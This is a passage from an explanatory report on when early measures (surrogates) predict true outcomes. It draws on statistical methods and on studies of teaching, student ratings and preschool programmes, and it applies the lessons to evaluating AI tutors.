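In 2006 Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit on the true outcome once we allow for the scatter around the regression line. An evaluator can use this threshold to interpret a particular early result, which R-squared doesn't make possible.

Suppose past trials of tutors give this line, with effects in standard deviations:

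exam effect = 0.6 × quiz effect − 0.02

Suppose also that 95% of new results should fall within 0.10 SD of the line. In practice, this margin widens for unusually large or small effects. A tutor that raises quiz scores by 0.10 SD has a predicted exam effect of 0.04 SD, with a range from −0.06 to 0.14, so it could easily lower exam scores. At a quiz gain of 0.20 SD, the prediction is 0.10 and the range starts at zero. The threshold is therefore 0.20 SD, and only a quiz gain above that is good evidence that exam scores will improve.

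A weaker relationship raises the threshold. Schultzberg defines the threshold slightly differently, as the early gain at which the risk of no real benefit falls to a chosen level. In his invented example, with that risk set at 5%, the threshold is 2.35 percentage points when R-squared is 0.9 and 6.28 points when it is 0.3. The threshold can also be impossible to reach. For 183 experiments on news headlines, he had an AI model rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings hardly predicted clicks (R-squared was 0.02), so with the risk set at 10%, a new headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale.

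### Unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent

It might seem that if a treatment works only through the surrogate in every single trial, then a larger effect on the surrogate must mean a larger effect on the outcome. Schultzberg proves otherwise with a simple construction, which these four kinds of trial illustrate:

| Trial | Effect on the surrogate | Change in outcome per point of surrogate | Effect on the outcome |
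|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each trial meets Prentice's criteria, because the treatment changes the outcome only by changing the surrogate. Yet an effect of +1 on the surrogate goes with benefit in one trial and harm in another, and so does an effect of +2. The relationship between the surrogate and the outcome differs from trial to trial, so the size of the effect on the surrogate doesn't predict the effect on the outcome. Time spent with a tutor could behave like this if students used the extra time to practice in some schools and to copy answers in others.

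A measure can also fail Prentice's test and still predict treatment effects. Suppose each of several tutors raises quiz and exam scores by the same amount, 5 points for one tutor and 8 for another, but a pupil's luck on the quiz is unrelated to their luck in the exam. The effect on the quiz then perfectly predicts the effect on the exam, so an evaluator could safely use the quiz to choose between tutors. But among pupils who scored 60 on the quiz, those who had the 5-point tutor will average 5 points more in the exam than those who didn't. Prentice's equation fails because knowing who had the tutor adds information about exam scores that the quiz score doesn't provide.

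### The surrogate paradox

The epoetin trial, in which the surrogate improved but more patients died, is an example of the *surrogate paradox*. Chen, Geng and Jia named the paradox in 2007, in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate satisfies Prentice's criteria or some later alternatives. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it can still occur when the surrogate has been proven to cause better outcomes on average, not just to correlate with them.

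In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise. One is a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate, like the separate harm in CAST. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives an older example. High doses of the hormone diethylstilbestrol shrank prostate tumours and slowed the disease, but men on a low dose or placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart.

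A shared cause can produce the paradox even when the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. For example, keen pupils might spend more time with an AI tutor and also do better in exams, so that each extra weekly hour goes with 4 more exam points. But if each hour replaces homework and lowers the score by a point, reminders that raise weekly use by two hours will lower scores by 2 points, while anyone relying on the correlation would expect a gain of 8. Randomly assigning the reminders would reveal the harm, but only once the exam has been taken. Randomizing them also wouldn't make pupils who use the tutor a lot comparable with those who use it little.

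Shared causes also make it harder to check Prentice's equation. Among pupils who spend five hours a week with the tutor, those who needed reminders to reach five hours are probably less keen than those who didn't. They may do worse in the exam for that reason alone, so researchers have to measure keenness and adjust for it as well.

The last route is the least intuitive, because it needs neither a direct effect nor a shared cause. The treatment may help one group of people and harm another, and the surrogate may matter much more to those it harms. In this example the surrogate is a habit, such as checking one's own work, that a person either has (1) or lacks (0):

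| Group | Share of people | Change in the surrogate | What the surrogate is worth to them | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident pupils | 60% | 0 to 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Struggling pupils | 40% | 1 to 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Average | | +0.2 | +2.6 | −1.4 |

The tutor's true effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, because it gives the habit to pupils who gain little from it and takes it away from pupils who need it. An evaluator who multiplied the average effect on the surrogate (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2) by the habit's average worth (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = +2.6) would instead forecast a gain of 0.52. Multiplying averages works only if the change in a person's surrogate is uncorrelated with how much that person benefits from it.

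Here the company could find the problem by looking at confident and struggling pupils separately, since the habit declines in one of the groups. But often nobody knows which groups to compare, and no researcher can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues explain in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) that even with an unlimited number of randomised trials, researchers could not learn how a treatment's effect on a person's surrogate relates to its effect on that person's outcome.

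Statisticians have found conditions that rule the paradox out for average effects. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three, taken from work by Parast and colleagues:

- Within each group, people with a higher surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment makes high values of the surrogate at least as common, wherever one draws the line for "high".
- At every level of the surrogate, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

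Suppose every pupil without the habit in the example has an outcome of 0. Pupils with the habit then do better in both the treated and the untreated group, and the tutor raises the share who have it from 40% to 60%, so the example meets the conditions on correlation and on the surrogate. It fails the remaining condition because pupils with the habit average 5 without the tutor but only 1 with it. A researcher would need the true outcomes of both groups to detect this failure, and those aren't available yet when a decision is made early.

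### What the tests need in practice

Ensor, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints*, counted 88 papers on how to evaluate surrogates, published over about ten years. All these methods require data from earlier trials that measured the true outcome, and such data are harder to find than methods.

| Test | Data required | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prentice's criteria | Surrogate and true outcome for the same people, with any shared causes | Showing that no effect remains |
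| Proportion explained | The same, with a total effect of at least four standard errors | Dividing by an uncertain number |
| Trial-level R-squared and threshold | Effects on both measures in many similar trials | Finding enough trials that are really similar |
| Conditions against the paradox | Both measures in the treated and untreated groups | Knowing that they will hold for the next treatment |

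Trial-level surrogacy needs only each experiment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, so the two need not be measured in the same people. This is a practical advantage for AI evaluation, where a company could compare the change in its AI tutor's score on a fixed set of test questions with the change in its pupils' exam results.

The result applies only to similar interventions, though, so a validated surrogate is still only a plausible guess for a new type of intervention. Fleming drew the same lesson from torcetrapib. Prentice thought that a series of blood pressure readings might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated for one drug may fail even for another in the same class if the two have different unintended effects.

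Adding more kinds of intervention to the graph can make an early measure look more predictive than it is. Schultzberg constructs two classes of product change in which the early effect does not predict the later one, so R-squared is 0 within each class. When the classes are combined, R-squared is 0.81. This can happen when one class has small effects on both measures and the other has large effects on both, because the fitted line then just connects two clusters of points. An evaluator therefore has to decide which interventions belong together before looking at the relationship.

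### Using a surrogate without trusting it

Recent work looks for ways to benefit from a surrogate that may not be valid. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) use an HIV trial of 2,139 adults as an example. They wanted to estimate the effect of three newer drug regimens, pooled into one group, on patients' CD4 cell counts after 96 weeks, compared with an older drug alone. The 96-week count was missing for 37% of patients, but everyone in the data had a 20-week count.

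One analysis used the week-20 count to help fill in missing results, without assuming that the drugs worked only through it. The estimated benefit was 62 cells per cubic millimetre, with a standard error of 9. When the researchers assumed that the week-20 count and the patients' initial characteristics captured the whole effect, the estimate halved to 31 and the standard error fell to 4. The second estimate was more precise but probably badly wrong, because the drugs still seemed to make a difference at week 96 among patients with similar week-20 counts, contrary to Prentice's equation.

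The researchers' method, SACES, calculates both the cautious estimate and the surrogate-based one, then uses the data to set how much weight each gets. It scores each possible mixture by adding its variance (its squared standard error) to its squared distance from the cautious estimate, after subtracting the part of that distance that chance would explain. Relying fully on the surrogate would have reduced the variance from about 85 to 15, but the squared distance was more than 900, so SACES gave the surrogate-based estimate a weight of only 8% and arrived at 60 cells. In simulations with 1,000 people, its confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow when the surrogate was moderately wrong, because a small bias couldn't be clearly distinguished from chance.

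Margueritte and colleagues instead combine several early measures into a new surrogate, choosing the combination whose treatment effect best matches the effect on the true outcome for different kinds of people. Economists' surrogate index also combines several measures. Using more measures makes it more plausible that together they capture the whole effect, but both methods still have to assume that they do. SACES doesn't need that assumption because it uses true outcomes from some of the people in the trial, so an evaluator who must decide before anyone's outcome is known can't use it.

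## Student ratings, practice scores and later learning, 2006–2019

Education researchers can often measure a true outcome without waiting decades, by testing students again after a week or following them into next year's courses. They have used these outcomes to check two early measures that teachers and universities rely on: how well students do during practice, and how much students say they have learned. Either measure can give higher scores to the worse way of teaching, partly because good teaching often makes students work harder and make more mistakes as they learn.

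### Practice scores and lasting learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines *learning* as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that lets people remember something much later and use it in new situations. *Performance* is what a teacher can observe during or just after practice, and it can rise or fall for temporary reasons.

Learning can happen without any visible improvement. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without a reward, and the rats kept taking wrong turns. On day 11 the researchers put food at the end, and the errors quickly dropped to the level of rats that had found food there from the start, because the unrewarded rats had already been learning the maze.

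Students can also perform better in practice while learning less. In a 2007 study by Rohrer and Taylor, students practised calculating the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some did all the problems on one shape before moving to the next, while others did them in mixed order. The students who took one shape at a time solved more problems during practice but did worse a week later, so a teacher who chose between the methods by practice scores would have picked the less effective one.

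Soderstrom and Bjork describe similar results for physical skills. British postal workers who practised a new typing system for several hours a day reached any given speed in fewer days than colleagues who spread their practice out, but they retained the skill less well. In another experiment, children threw beanbags at a target three feet away. Those who had practised only from two and four feet were more accurate than those who had practised only from three feet.

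Two study methods can produce similar scores at first but different scores later. High school students who studied French vocabulary for 30 minutes in one session did about as well on an immediate test as students who studied for ten minutes on each of three days. A week later, the students who had spread out their study remembered more. In a separate study of foreign vocabulary, the advantage of spreading out study lasted for several years.

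Robert Bjork calls conditions that slow practice but improve retention "desirable difficulties". According to Bjork and Yan (2016), they help because learners process the material more deeply and with more effort. A student who has just found the volume of three cones can reuse the same formula for the fourth. With mixed problems, the student must first work out which formula applies, and a later test requires the same skill. But a confusing explanation also lowers practice scores, and there is no reason to expect it to help, so an evaluator can't simply prefer whichever method produces more errors.

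### Rereading and recalling

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read it during four study periods. Another read it during three periods and then wrote down everything they could remember. The last group read it during one period and then tried to recall it three times, without being told what they had missed. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half of each group took a final test five minutes later, and the other half took it after a week.

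| Method | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week | Students' forecast (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four study periods | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Three study periods, one recall | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| One study period, three recalls | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

After a week, the order of the methods was the reverse of their order on the immediate test and in the students' forecasts. Psychologists call the benefit of recall practice the *testing effect*. It appeared even though students who only reread the passage read it about 14 times, while those who recalled it three times read it only three or four times. *Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect* (2018) points out that rereading is a demanding comparison, because rereaders see the whole text again, while students taking a test revisit only the 70% or so they can remember.

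However, the group that recalled three times worked for 35 minutes and the rereading group for 20, because a recall period lasted ten minutes and a study period five. The extra time can't explain the whole result, because the researchers had already found the same reversal in an experiment with 120 students and equal periods of seven minutes. Rereading led by 81% to 75% after five minutes, but recall led by 68% to 54% after two days and by 56% to 42% after a week. The gap was 14 points on both later tests, so waiting two days would have been enough to choose the better method.

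The students also rated how interesting the passage was. The group that recalled it three times rated it 4.6, and the rereaders rated it 3.8. An evaluator who relied on these ratings would have chosen the better method, but probably by luck, since the rereaders may just have been bored after so many readings.

### Feeling that you have learned

Students can misjudge how much they learned even in the past hour. Deslauriers and colleagues tested this in large introductory physics courses at Harvard (*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, 2019). They randomly assigned students either to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class, where students worked on problems in groups and the instructor gave feedback. Both classes had the same content and handouts, and the groups later swapped methods for another topic. At the end of each class, students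 answered a survey about how much they felt they had learned, then took a multiple-choice test (Deslauriers and McCarty, *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*).

Students scored higher after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. The researchers think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. In *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019) propose a similar explanation for why people avoid effective ways of studying. In interviews, some of the physics students complained that the active classes felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*.

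The physics test took place minutes after the survey, so the students had misjudged learning that had already happened. An evaluator could have avoided this error by using the test instead of the survey. That would not have worked in Roediger and Karpicke's study, where rereading led to higher scores on the immediate test.

Unlike the Harvard students, the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised trial in which students tried both methods, felt they learned more in the active sessions. They also enjoyed those sessions more and rated the instructor as more effective. The paper suggests that students with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey of university courses, agrees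 with the Harvard result. It found that 67.5% of students in active courses felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture courses, but it didn't assign students to courses at random.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Most of these experiments followed students for a week or less. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy to compare professors by how their students did in later courses. Every student there must take about 30 core courses, so even those who plan to specialise in the humanities go on from Calculus I to Calculus II, statistics, physics and several engineering courses. At most universities, students put off by a bad calculus professor could avoid mathematics afterwards, and a study of later courses would miss them.

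Students can't choose their professors in these courses. The registrar's computer first spreads women across the classes, then male athletes, then everyone else, and assigns students at random within each group. To check that the assignment was random, Carrell and West compared each real class with 10,000 classes drawn at random from the same students. They ran 80 checks with each of two statistical tests. One test found a problem in one case and the other in three, while chance alone would produce about four per test.

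All professors teaching a course follow the same syllabus, and their students take the same exam at the same time. The mathematics professors divide the marking by question, so one professor marks question 1 for every student and another marks question 2. Calculus I had no quizzes or assignments set by individual professors, so a lenient professor couldn't raise students' marks. The published study therefore concentrates on calculus.

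A professor's *value added* is how much better or worse their students do than similar students taught by others. Carrell and West estimated it twice for each calculus professor, once from calculus scores and once from scores in the later courses. In simplified form, with scores in SD:

calculus score = background + term + professor's early effect + class effect + chance

later score = background + term + professor's later effect + class effect + chance

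The professor in both lines is the one who taught the student calculus. "Background" includes entrance test scores, school record and physical fitness. The class effect covers anything else that made a whole class do well or badly, such as a few lively students. Class effects had an SD of about 0.16, three times as large as the differences between professors, so you can't tell much about a professor from a single class. Professors in the data taught nearly seven classes each on average, so the researchers could separate professor effects from class effects.

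A professor one SD better than average raised calculus scores by about 0.05 SD, or roughly 0.6% of the final mark. Calculus professors also made a difference of about 0.05 SD to scores in later courses, but the same professors didn't do well on both measures. Carrell and West estimated that −14% of the calculus effect carried over, so a professor who raised calculus scores by 0.10 SD would lower later scores by 0.014 SD on average. They cite an estimate that about 20% of a schoolteacher's effect lasts into the next year.

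Students gave higher ratings to the professors whose students did well in calculus. The table's unit is one SD of the differences between professors, so a figure of 1 corresponds to at most about 0.05 SD in students' scores.

| Professor | Difference in calculus effect | Difference in later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rated one point higher for helping students learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |
| More than three years' teaching experience | −0.79 | +0.66 |
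| Associate or full professor, compared with lecturers | −0.69 | +0.70 |
| Has the highest degree in the field | −0.28 | +0.38 |

The figures for degrees could easily be due to chance, and those for academic rank are borderline. Ratings on the other five questions the paper reports showed the same pattern as the first row. One professor ranked last for later results but sixth for ratings and seventh for calculus results.

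### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Carrell and West conclude that professors who excel in the first course "harm" their students' later results. Every student had a professor, so "harm" here means doing less for students than other professors do. Even in that sense, the word is stronger than the direct evidence, because the −14% estimate is not significantly different from zero and its margin of error includes the possibility that the calculus gains lasted in full.

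Their estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15 between early and later effects. When they ranked the professors, the correlation was −0.68, but they based the ranks on figures that the statistical model had already smoothed, which may have exaggerated the pattern. The comparison with ratings uses the same smoothed figures and shows only a small difference, with later scores at most 0.02 SD lower for each additional rating point. The safest conclusion is that neither calculus results nor ratings identified the professors whose students did well later.

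The pattern also depends on the subject. In an earlier version of the study, chemistry and physics gave similar results to calculus, although professors in those two subjects could set some of their own assignments and mark their own students' exams. The mathematician Keith Devlin writes in *Student Teaching Evaluations are Effective, but Not in the Way You Think* that in the humanities, professors' rank, experience and qualifications had almost no relationship with students' results. Later humanities courses may depend less on what a student learned in the first one.

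The researchers could only speculate about the cause. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to the test while more experienced colleagues covered the subject more broadly. An easy first course might also have given students a false idea of their ability, or bad study habits. A less flattering explanation for the experienced professors is that disappointing calculus marks made their students work harder afterwards. The later gain would then be real, but an AI tutor that copied those professors' teaching might not produce it unless its pupils also received disappointing marks.

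### The same question in Milan

Air Force cadets have military duties and a guaranteed job, so they may behave differently from other students. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) studied students who started in 1998 at a more ordinary institution, Bocconi University in Milan, which teaches economics, management and law. Bocconi made a new random assignment of these students to classes for each compulsory course. Within each degree programme, all classes in a course covered the same material and took the same exam.

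But Bocconi's teachers usually marked their own students' papers, so a high average might only have reflected generous marking. Braga and colleagues therefore estimated how effective a course's teachers were from their students' grades in other compulsory courses, taken in the same term or later. They adjusted for factors such as class size, class ability and the timetable.

In a draft from July 2011, students of the most effective teacher in a course went on to score about 0.23 SD higher than students of the least effective one. The researchers valued that difference at 1.4% of starting pay, or €14 a month. Another draft from 2011 gives a gap of 0.43 SD, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain. The gap between the best and worst teachers is also naturally larger than the one-SD difference that Carrell and West report, so the figures from the two universities aren't directly comparable.

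Students rated their teachers in the last week or so of term, before the exam. More effective teachers got worse ratings, while teachers whose students later got high grades in that course's exam got better ones. The proposed explanation, similar to the one from Harvard, is that effective teachers demand more effort and students rate how the course felt to them. Weaker students find the effort harder, so they should be the ones who give good teachers lower ratings. Consistent with this, ratings agreed better with effectiveness in classes with more high-ability students. This may also help explain why the medical students appreciated their active classes.

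Braga and colleagues also matched the questionnaires to weather records. Students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, even though the questions covered the whole term and students answered them before that day's lecture. The weather can't have changed the teaching they had already received, so the ratings must partly have reflected their mood.

Universities use student ratings to decide whom to hire and promote, which gives teachers a reason to seek high ratings. Pellizzari argued in a radio report by WUTC (2014) that ratings may therefore encourage the opposite of good teaching.

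Other studies suggest that the relationship is not always negative. In 2017, Uttl, White and Gonzalez reanalysed studies in which several teachers taught the same course, and found almost no relationship between ratings and how much students learned. In 2021, Insler, McQuoid, Rahman and Smith used a design like Carrell and West's at the US Naval Academy, but found that professors who raised scores on a common final exam also raised their students' results in the next course. Professors who gave generous marks for work they graded themselves harmed their students' later results, apparently because students then underestimated how hard the subject was. A good score on a common exam may therefore be a reasonable surrogate for later learning in some settings, provided the teacher can't influence the marking.

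### Using the design for AI tutors

An evaluator could compare AI tutors much as these universities compared teachers. The evaluator would randomly assign each pupil a tutor for the first unit of a course. All pupils would then take the same second unit, which builds on the first, and the same test at the end of it. The second unit and the test would have to be compulsory, or pupils whom a tutor discouraged might be missing from the results.

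If pupils kept the same tutor in the second unit, the test would measure the combined effect of help in both units. To avoid this, all pupils could work without AI during the second unit, or the evaluator could randomly reassign tutors, as the Air Force Academy did with professors.

The people who build or rate the tutors shouldn't write or mark the test. Its questions should also be new, which Carrell and West note removes the incentive to coach students on old ones. For an AI tutor, this also means keeping the questions out of its training data. Pupils can still rate the tutor after the first unit, so the evaluator can check whether the ratings would have picked the right tutor.

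The number of pupils depends on how small a difference matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d SD at the usual 5% threshold, each tutor needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

pupils, if chance assigns them individually. The invented gap of 0.30 SD between Tutor A and Tutor B would require about 175 pupils for each. A gap of 0.05 SD, the typical difference between calculus professors, would require almost 6,300. A professor who teaches 20 students at a time could never reach that number in a term, but a popular AI tutor could.

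Waiting for the second unit to end may still take too long. A shorter delay is sometimes enough, as two days were for ranking rereading and recall, but those students only had to remember a passage of fewer than 300 words. The calculus final came at the end of a whole course, and its scores still didn't show which professors' students would do best in later courses.

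## Childhood programmes followed into adult life, 2005–2024

Preschool programmes are meant to change how children's lives turn out, which nobody can check for twenty years or more. Governments therefore tend to judge them by test scores, which are available much sooner. Several research teams have now followed children long enough to see whether the early scores would have led to the right decision about a programme.

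### Finding the children again

A study of long-term outcomes needs a comparison group from the start. Few parents would agree to have their child's preschool place assigned at random, but a lottery is a fair way to fill places when a programme has too many applicants. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 children from poor families who had applied to 79 oversubscribed preschool sites in Tennessee. Random draws gave 1,852 children an offer and put the other 1,138 on a waiting list.

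A lottery decides who gets an offer, but parents decide who attends. In Tennessee, 87% of the children with an offer went to the state preschool, and so did 34% of those on the waiting list. Comparing the children who attended with those who didn't would bring the parents' choices back in. Researchers instead compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who didn't, then scale up the result:

effect of attending = effect of an offer / (0.87 − 0.34)

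If an offer lowers scores by 0.10 SD, attending lowers them by about 0.19 SD for the children whose attendance depended on the lottery.

The next problem is attrition. McCord's team traced the Cambridge-Somerville men one by one, whereas newer studies mostly use tax, school and court records. Tennessee's school records still covered 90% of the children in sixth grade, when most were 11 or 12. But a state's records omit anyone who leaves the state. In *Charter Schools and Labor Market Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer (2016) linked Texas school and earnings records and found no earnings for about 26% of former pupils, whom they count as earning nothing in their main analysis.

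If 100 former pupils earn $20,000 each and five move to another state, the files count those five as earning nothing, and average earnings fall to $19,000. A school that sends more pupils to distant universities can therefore seem to have made them poorer. Dobbie and Fryer got similar results whether they left such people out or estimated their earnings, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

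Researchers also need permission to measure anything the records don't contain. For the first group of children in Tennessee, officials let the team contact parents only by mail, and 24% agreed to extra testing. For the second group, the team asked parents as they filled in the preschool application, and 68% agreed. A company that wants to know how users of its AI tutor do later has the same reason to ask their permission when they sign up.

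Long studies also collect so many outcomes that some will look good or bad by chance. If a programme has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the main outcomes before seeing the data. Durkin and colleagues didn't register their plans in advance, though state test scores were an obvious main outcome for a programme meant to help children at school.

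### When fading scores were a false alarm

The Perry Preschool Project enrolled 123 poor Black children with low IQ scores in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in the 1960s. The researchers assigned 58 of them, largely at random, to daily classes and weekly home visits from a teacher, usually for two years. At age five these children scored 11 IQ points higher than the others. By age eight the gap was about one point, so an evaluator who judged the programme by IQ would have concluded that it had failed.

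In 2005 the researchers published results for the participants at age 40. By then 36% of the preschool group had been arrested at least five times, compared with 55% of the control group. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 36 percentage points. In the preschool group, 60% earned $20,000 a year or more, compared with 40% of the controls. IQ was an unlucky choice of early measure, because at 14 the preschool group was still well ahead on tests of school subjects.

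The Perry researchers had dozens of outcomes to choose from. When the economist Michael Anderson corrected for this in 2008, he found lasting benefits for girls but not for boys. James Heckman and colleagues later used different methods and found benefits for both.

From 1985, researchers on Project STAR in Tennessee randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to small or normal-sized classes between kindergarten and third grade. In *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) linked 95% of the pupils to tax records. They measured the quality of a pupil's class by the classmates' test scores at the end of the year, which reflect the teacher, the other children and anything else the class shared. Pupils earned about $50 (0.3%) more a year at age 27 for each percentile point of class quality.

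By eighth grade, class quality had no significant effect on test scores, but it still improved "non-cognitive" skills such as effort and good behaviour in class. Those skills accounted for more of the later gain in earnings than test scores did, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty policies.

In this case, the kindergarten scores were a better guide to adult outcomes than the eighth-grade scores. An evaluator who waited eight years out of caution would have dismissed a real effect that was visible at the end of the first year. A surrogate measured closer in time to the true outcome doesn't necessarily predict it better.

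Small classes raised early scores by about five percentile points and college attendance at age 20 by 1.8 percentage points. Chetty and colleagues found no significant effect on earnings at 27, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile gain.

*The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) used admissions lotteries to study more than 4,000 four-year-olds who applied to the city's public preschools between 1997 and 2003. Attending preschool raised the share who went straight from high school to college by 8.3 percentage points and the share who finished high school by 6 points. It had no detectable effect on their state test scores between preschool and the end of high school, but it reduced several kinds of disciplinary trouble, including time in juvenile detention. Behaviour would therefore have been a better early sign of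 the later benefits than test scores.

Another Boston study, by Weiland and colleagues, also found no effect on third-grade tests, but it made a different comparison, between children who won a place at their first-choice preschool and children who lost that lottery. Of those who lost, 72% went to another of the city's public preschools and only about 3% went to no preschool. The result therefore provides little evidence about the value of preschool itself, since it mainly measures the value of getting the first choice.

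### Early gains and later losses in Tennessee

*A Randomized Control Trial of the Effects of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten* (Lipsey, Farran and Hofer, 2015) reports on the 1,076 children in the Tennessee preschool trial whose parents had agreed to extra testing. At the end of the preschool year, children who had attended were about 0.3 SD ahead of those who had not on a combined achievement score. Most of the lead had gone by the end of kindergarten, and by third grade the children who had attended were behind. The table gives the effects on state tests, in SD, for the full group of 2,990.

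| Subject | Third grade: offer | Third grade: attending | Sixth grade: offer | Sixth grade: attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Mathematics | −0.12 | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Science | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.25 |

Only the third-grade reading result could easily be due to chance. By sixth grade, 27% of the children offered a place had a disciplinary offence on record, compared with 23% of the others, and 11.7% were receiving special education, compared with 8.4%. The special education figures are harder to interpret because most of the preschools were inside elementary schools, so staff had an extra year to notice a child's difficulties, and children tend to keep the designation once they have it.

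The children in the smaller group, who had shown the early gains, were also behind in sixth grade, though by less (0.11 SD in mathematics for being offered a place), so the reversal did not come from testing different children early and late. Attrition is also unlikely to explain it. The share of missing results differed by less than two percentage points between the groups, and the effects on test scores barely changed when Durkin and colleagues estimated the missing results. The effects on special education and serious offences are less certain, because they shrank and lost statistical significance in that check.

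Nobody knows why the programme did harm. It met nine of the ten quality standards that a national institute then recommended, and the two groups later went to equally good schools. Durkin and colleagues speculate that in a class of 20 four-year-olds, adults have to control behaviour so closely that children get little practice in controlling themselves. Of the children in the smaller group who did not attend, 63% were looked after at home. Steve Barnett, who directs the institute, told The Hechinger Report that it was inappropriate to generalise to preschools outside Tennessee because the cause was so uncertain.

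The trial also provides no evidence yet about adult life. The team gathered graduation records and college entrance scores under an Institute of Education Sciences grant that ended in June 2025, but the funder's project page, *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19*, lists no paper later than the one on sixth grade. Boston's state test scores did not reflect the gain in college attendance, and Tennessee's might also miss a benefit. But discipline improved in Boston and got worse in Tennessee, which makes a hidden benefit less likely.

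### Texas schools that raised scores

Charter schools are publicly funded but privately run. Some follow a "No Excuses" model, with strict rules on behaviour, uniforms and a longer school day. Texas had not kept the admission lottery records, so Dobbie and Fryer compared pupils at 57 charter schools with 376,208 other pupils, matched by sex, race, year and elementary school. They also adjusted for earlier test scores. The table shows the effect of each year at a charter school, with earnings measured when the former pupils were in their mid-twenties.

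| | No Excuses schools | Other charter schools |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 2,550 | 8,537 |
| State test scores | +0.093 SD | −0.034 SD |
| Enrolment in four-year colleges | +2.8 points | −1.0 point |
| Annual earnings | +$129 | −$370 |
| Earnings forecast from mathematics scores | +$321 | −$159 |
| Earnings forecast from reading scores | +$159 | −$31 |

In the first version of their paper, from 2016, Dobbie and Fryer described the No Excuses schools' effect on earnings as small and statistically insignificant. This result does not firmly establish that the scores were falsely reassuring. The 95% confidence interval around the $129 estimate runs from about −$71 to $330, so the data are consistent with no effect on earnings and also with the full effect in either forecast. In later versions, they describe the estimate as about what the scores would lead one to expect.

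The clearest mismatch is at the other charter schools, where earnings fell by more than either forecast predicted. Scores there correctly indicated a loss, but a smaller one. Pupils who chose charter schools may also have differed from other pupils in ways the researchers couldn't measure. In Boston and New York, this kind of matching gave results similar to those from lotteries, but in Denver it gave an effect on scores of 0.3 SD, compared with 0.5 SD from lotteries.

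Dobbie and Fryer then compared the schools with one another. Among schools with below-median effects on scores, a 0.1 SD higher effect on scores was associated with an effect on annual earnings about $1,510 higher. Above the median, the same difference in scores was associated with only $624, and that estimate is less certain. Effects on scores were therefore more useful for identifying harmful schools than for picking out the best ones. Effects on high school graduation predicted effects on earnings in both groups.

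### The dispute over school choice

In *Do Impacts on Test Scores Even Matter?*, Hitt, McShane and Wolf (2018) collected 39 estimates from studies of more than 20 school choice programmes, such as charter schools and vouchers for private schools. Each study had measured both test scores and attainment, meaning high school graduation, college enrolment or a degree. They concluded that a programme's effect on scores only weakly predicts its effect on attainment. In Washington, DC, for example, the offer of a voucher raised the graduation rate by 12 percentage points, although it had shown no large or consistent effects on reading and mathematics in earlier years.

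Michael Petrilli, president of the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, objected to the review in a series that began with Education Next's *Evaluating the Impact of School Choice on Short- and Long-Term Outcomes*. He thought it should have left out vocational schools, selective schools and high schools that offer college courses. A vocational school may keep teenagers from dropping out while spending less time on tested subjects, so it would not be surprising if its effects on graduation and test scores differed. Among the remaining studies, he found that most programmes improved both scores and attainment. A reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that he had dropped more than a third of the studies that linked scores to graduation.

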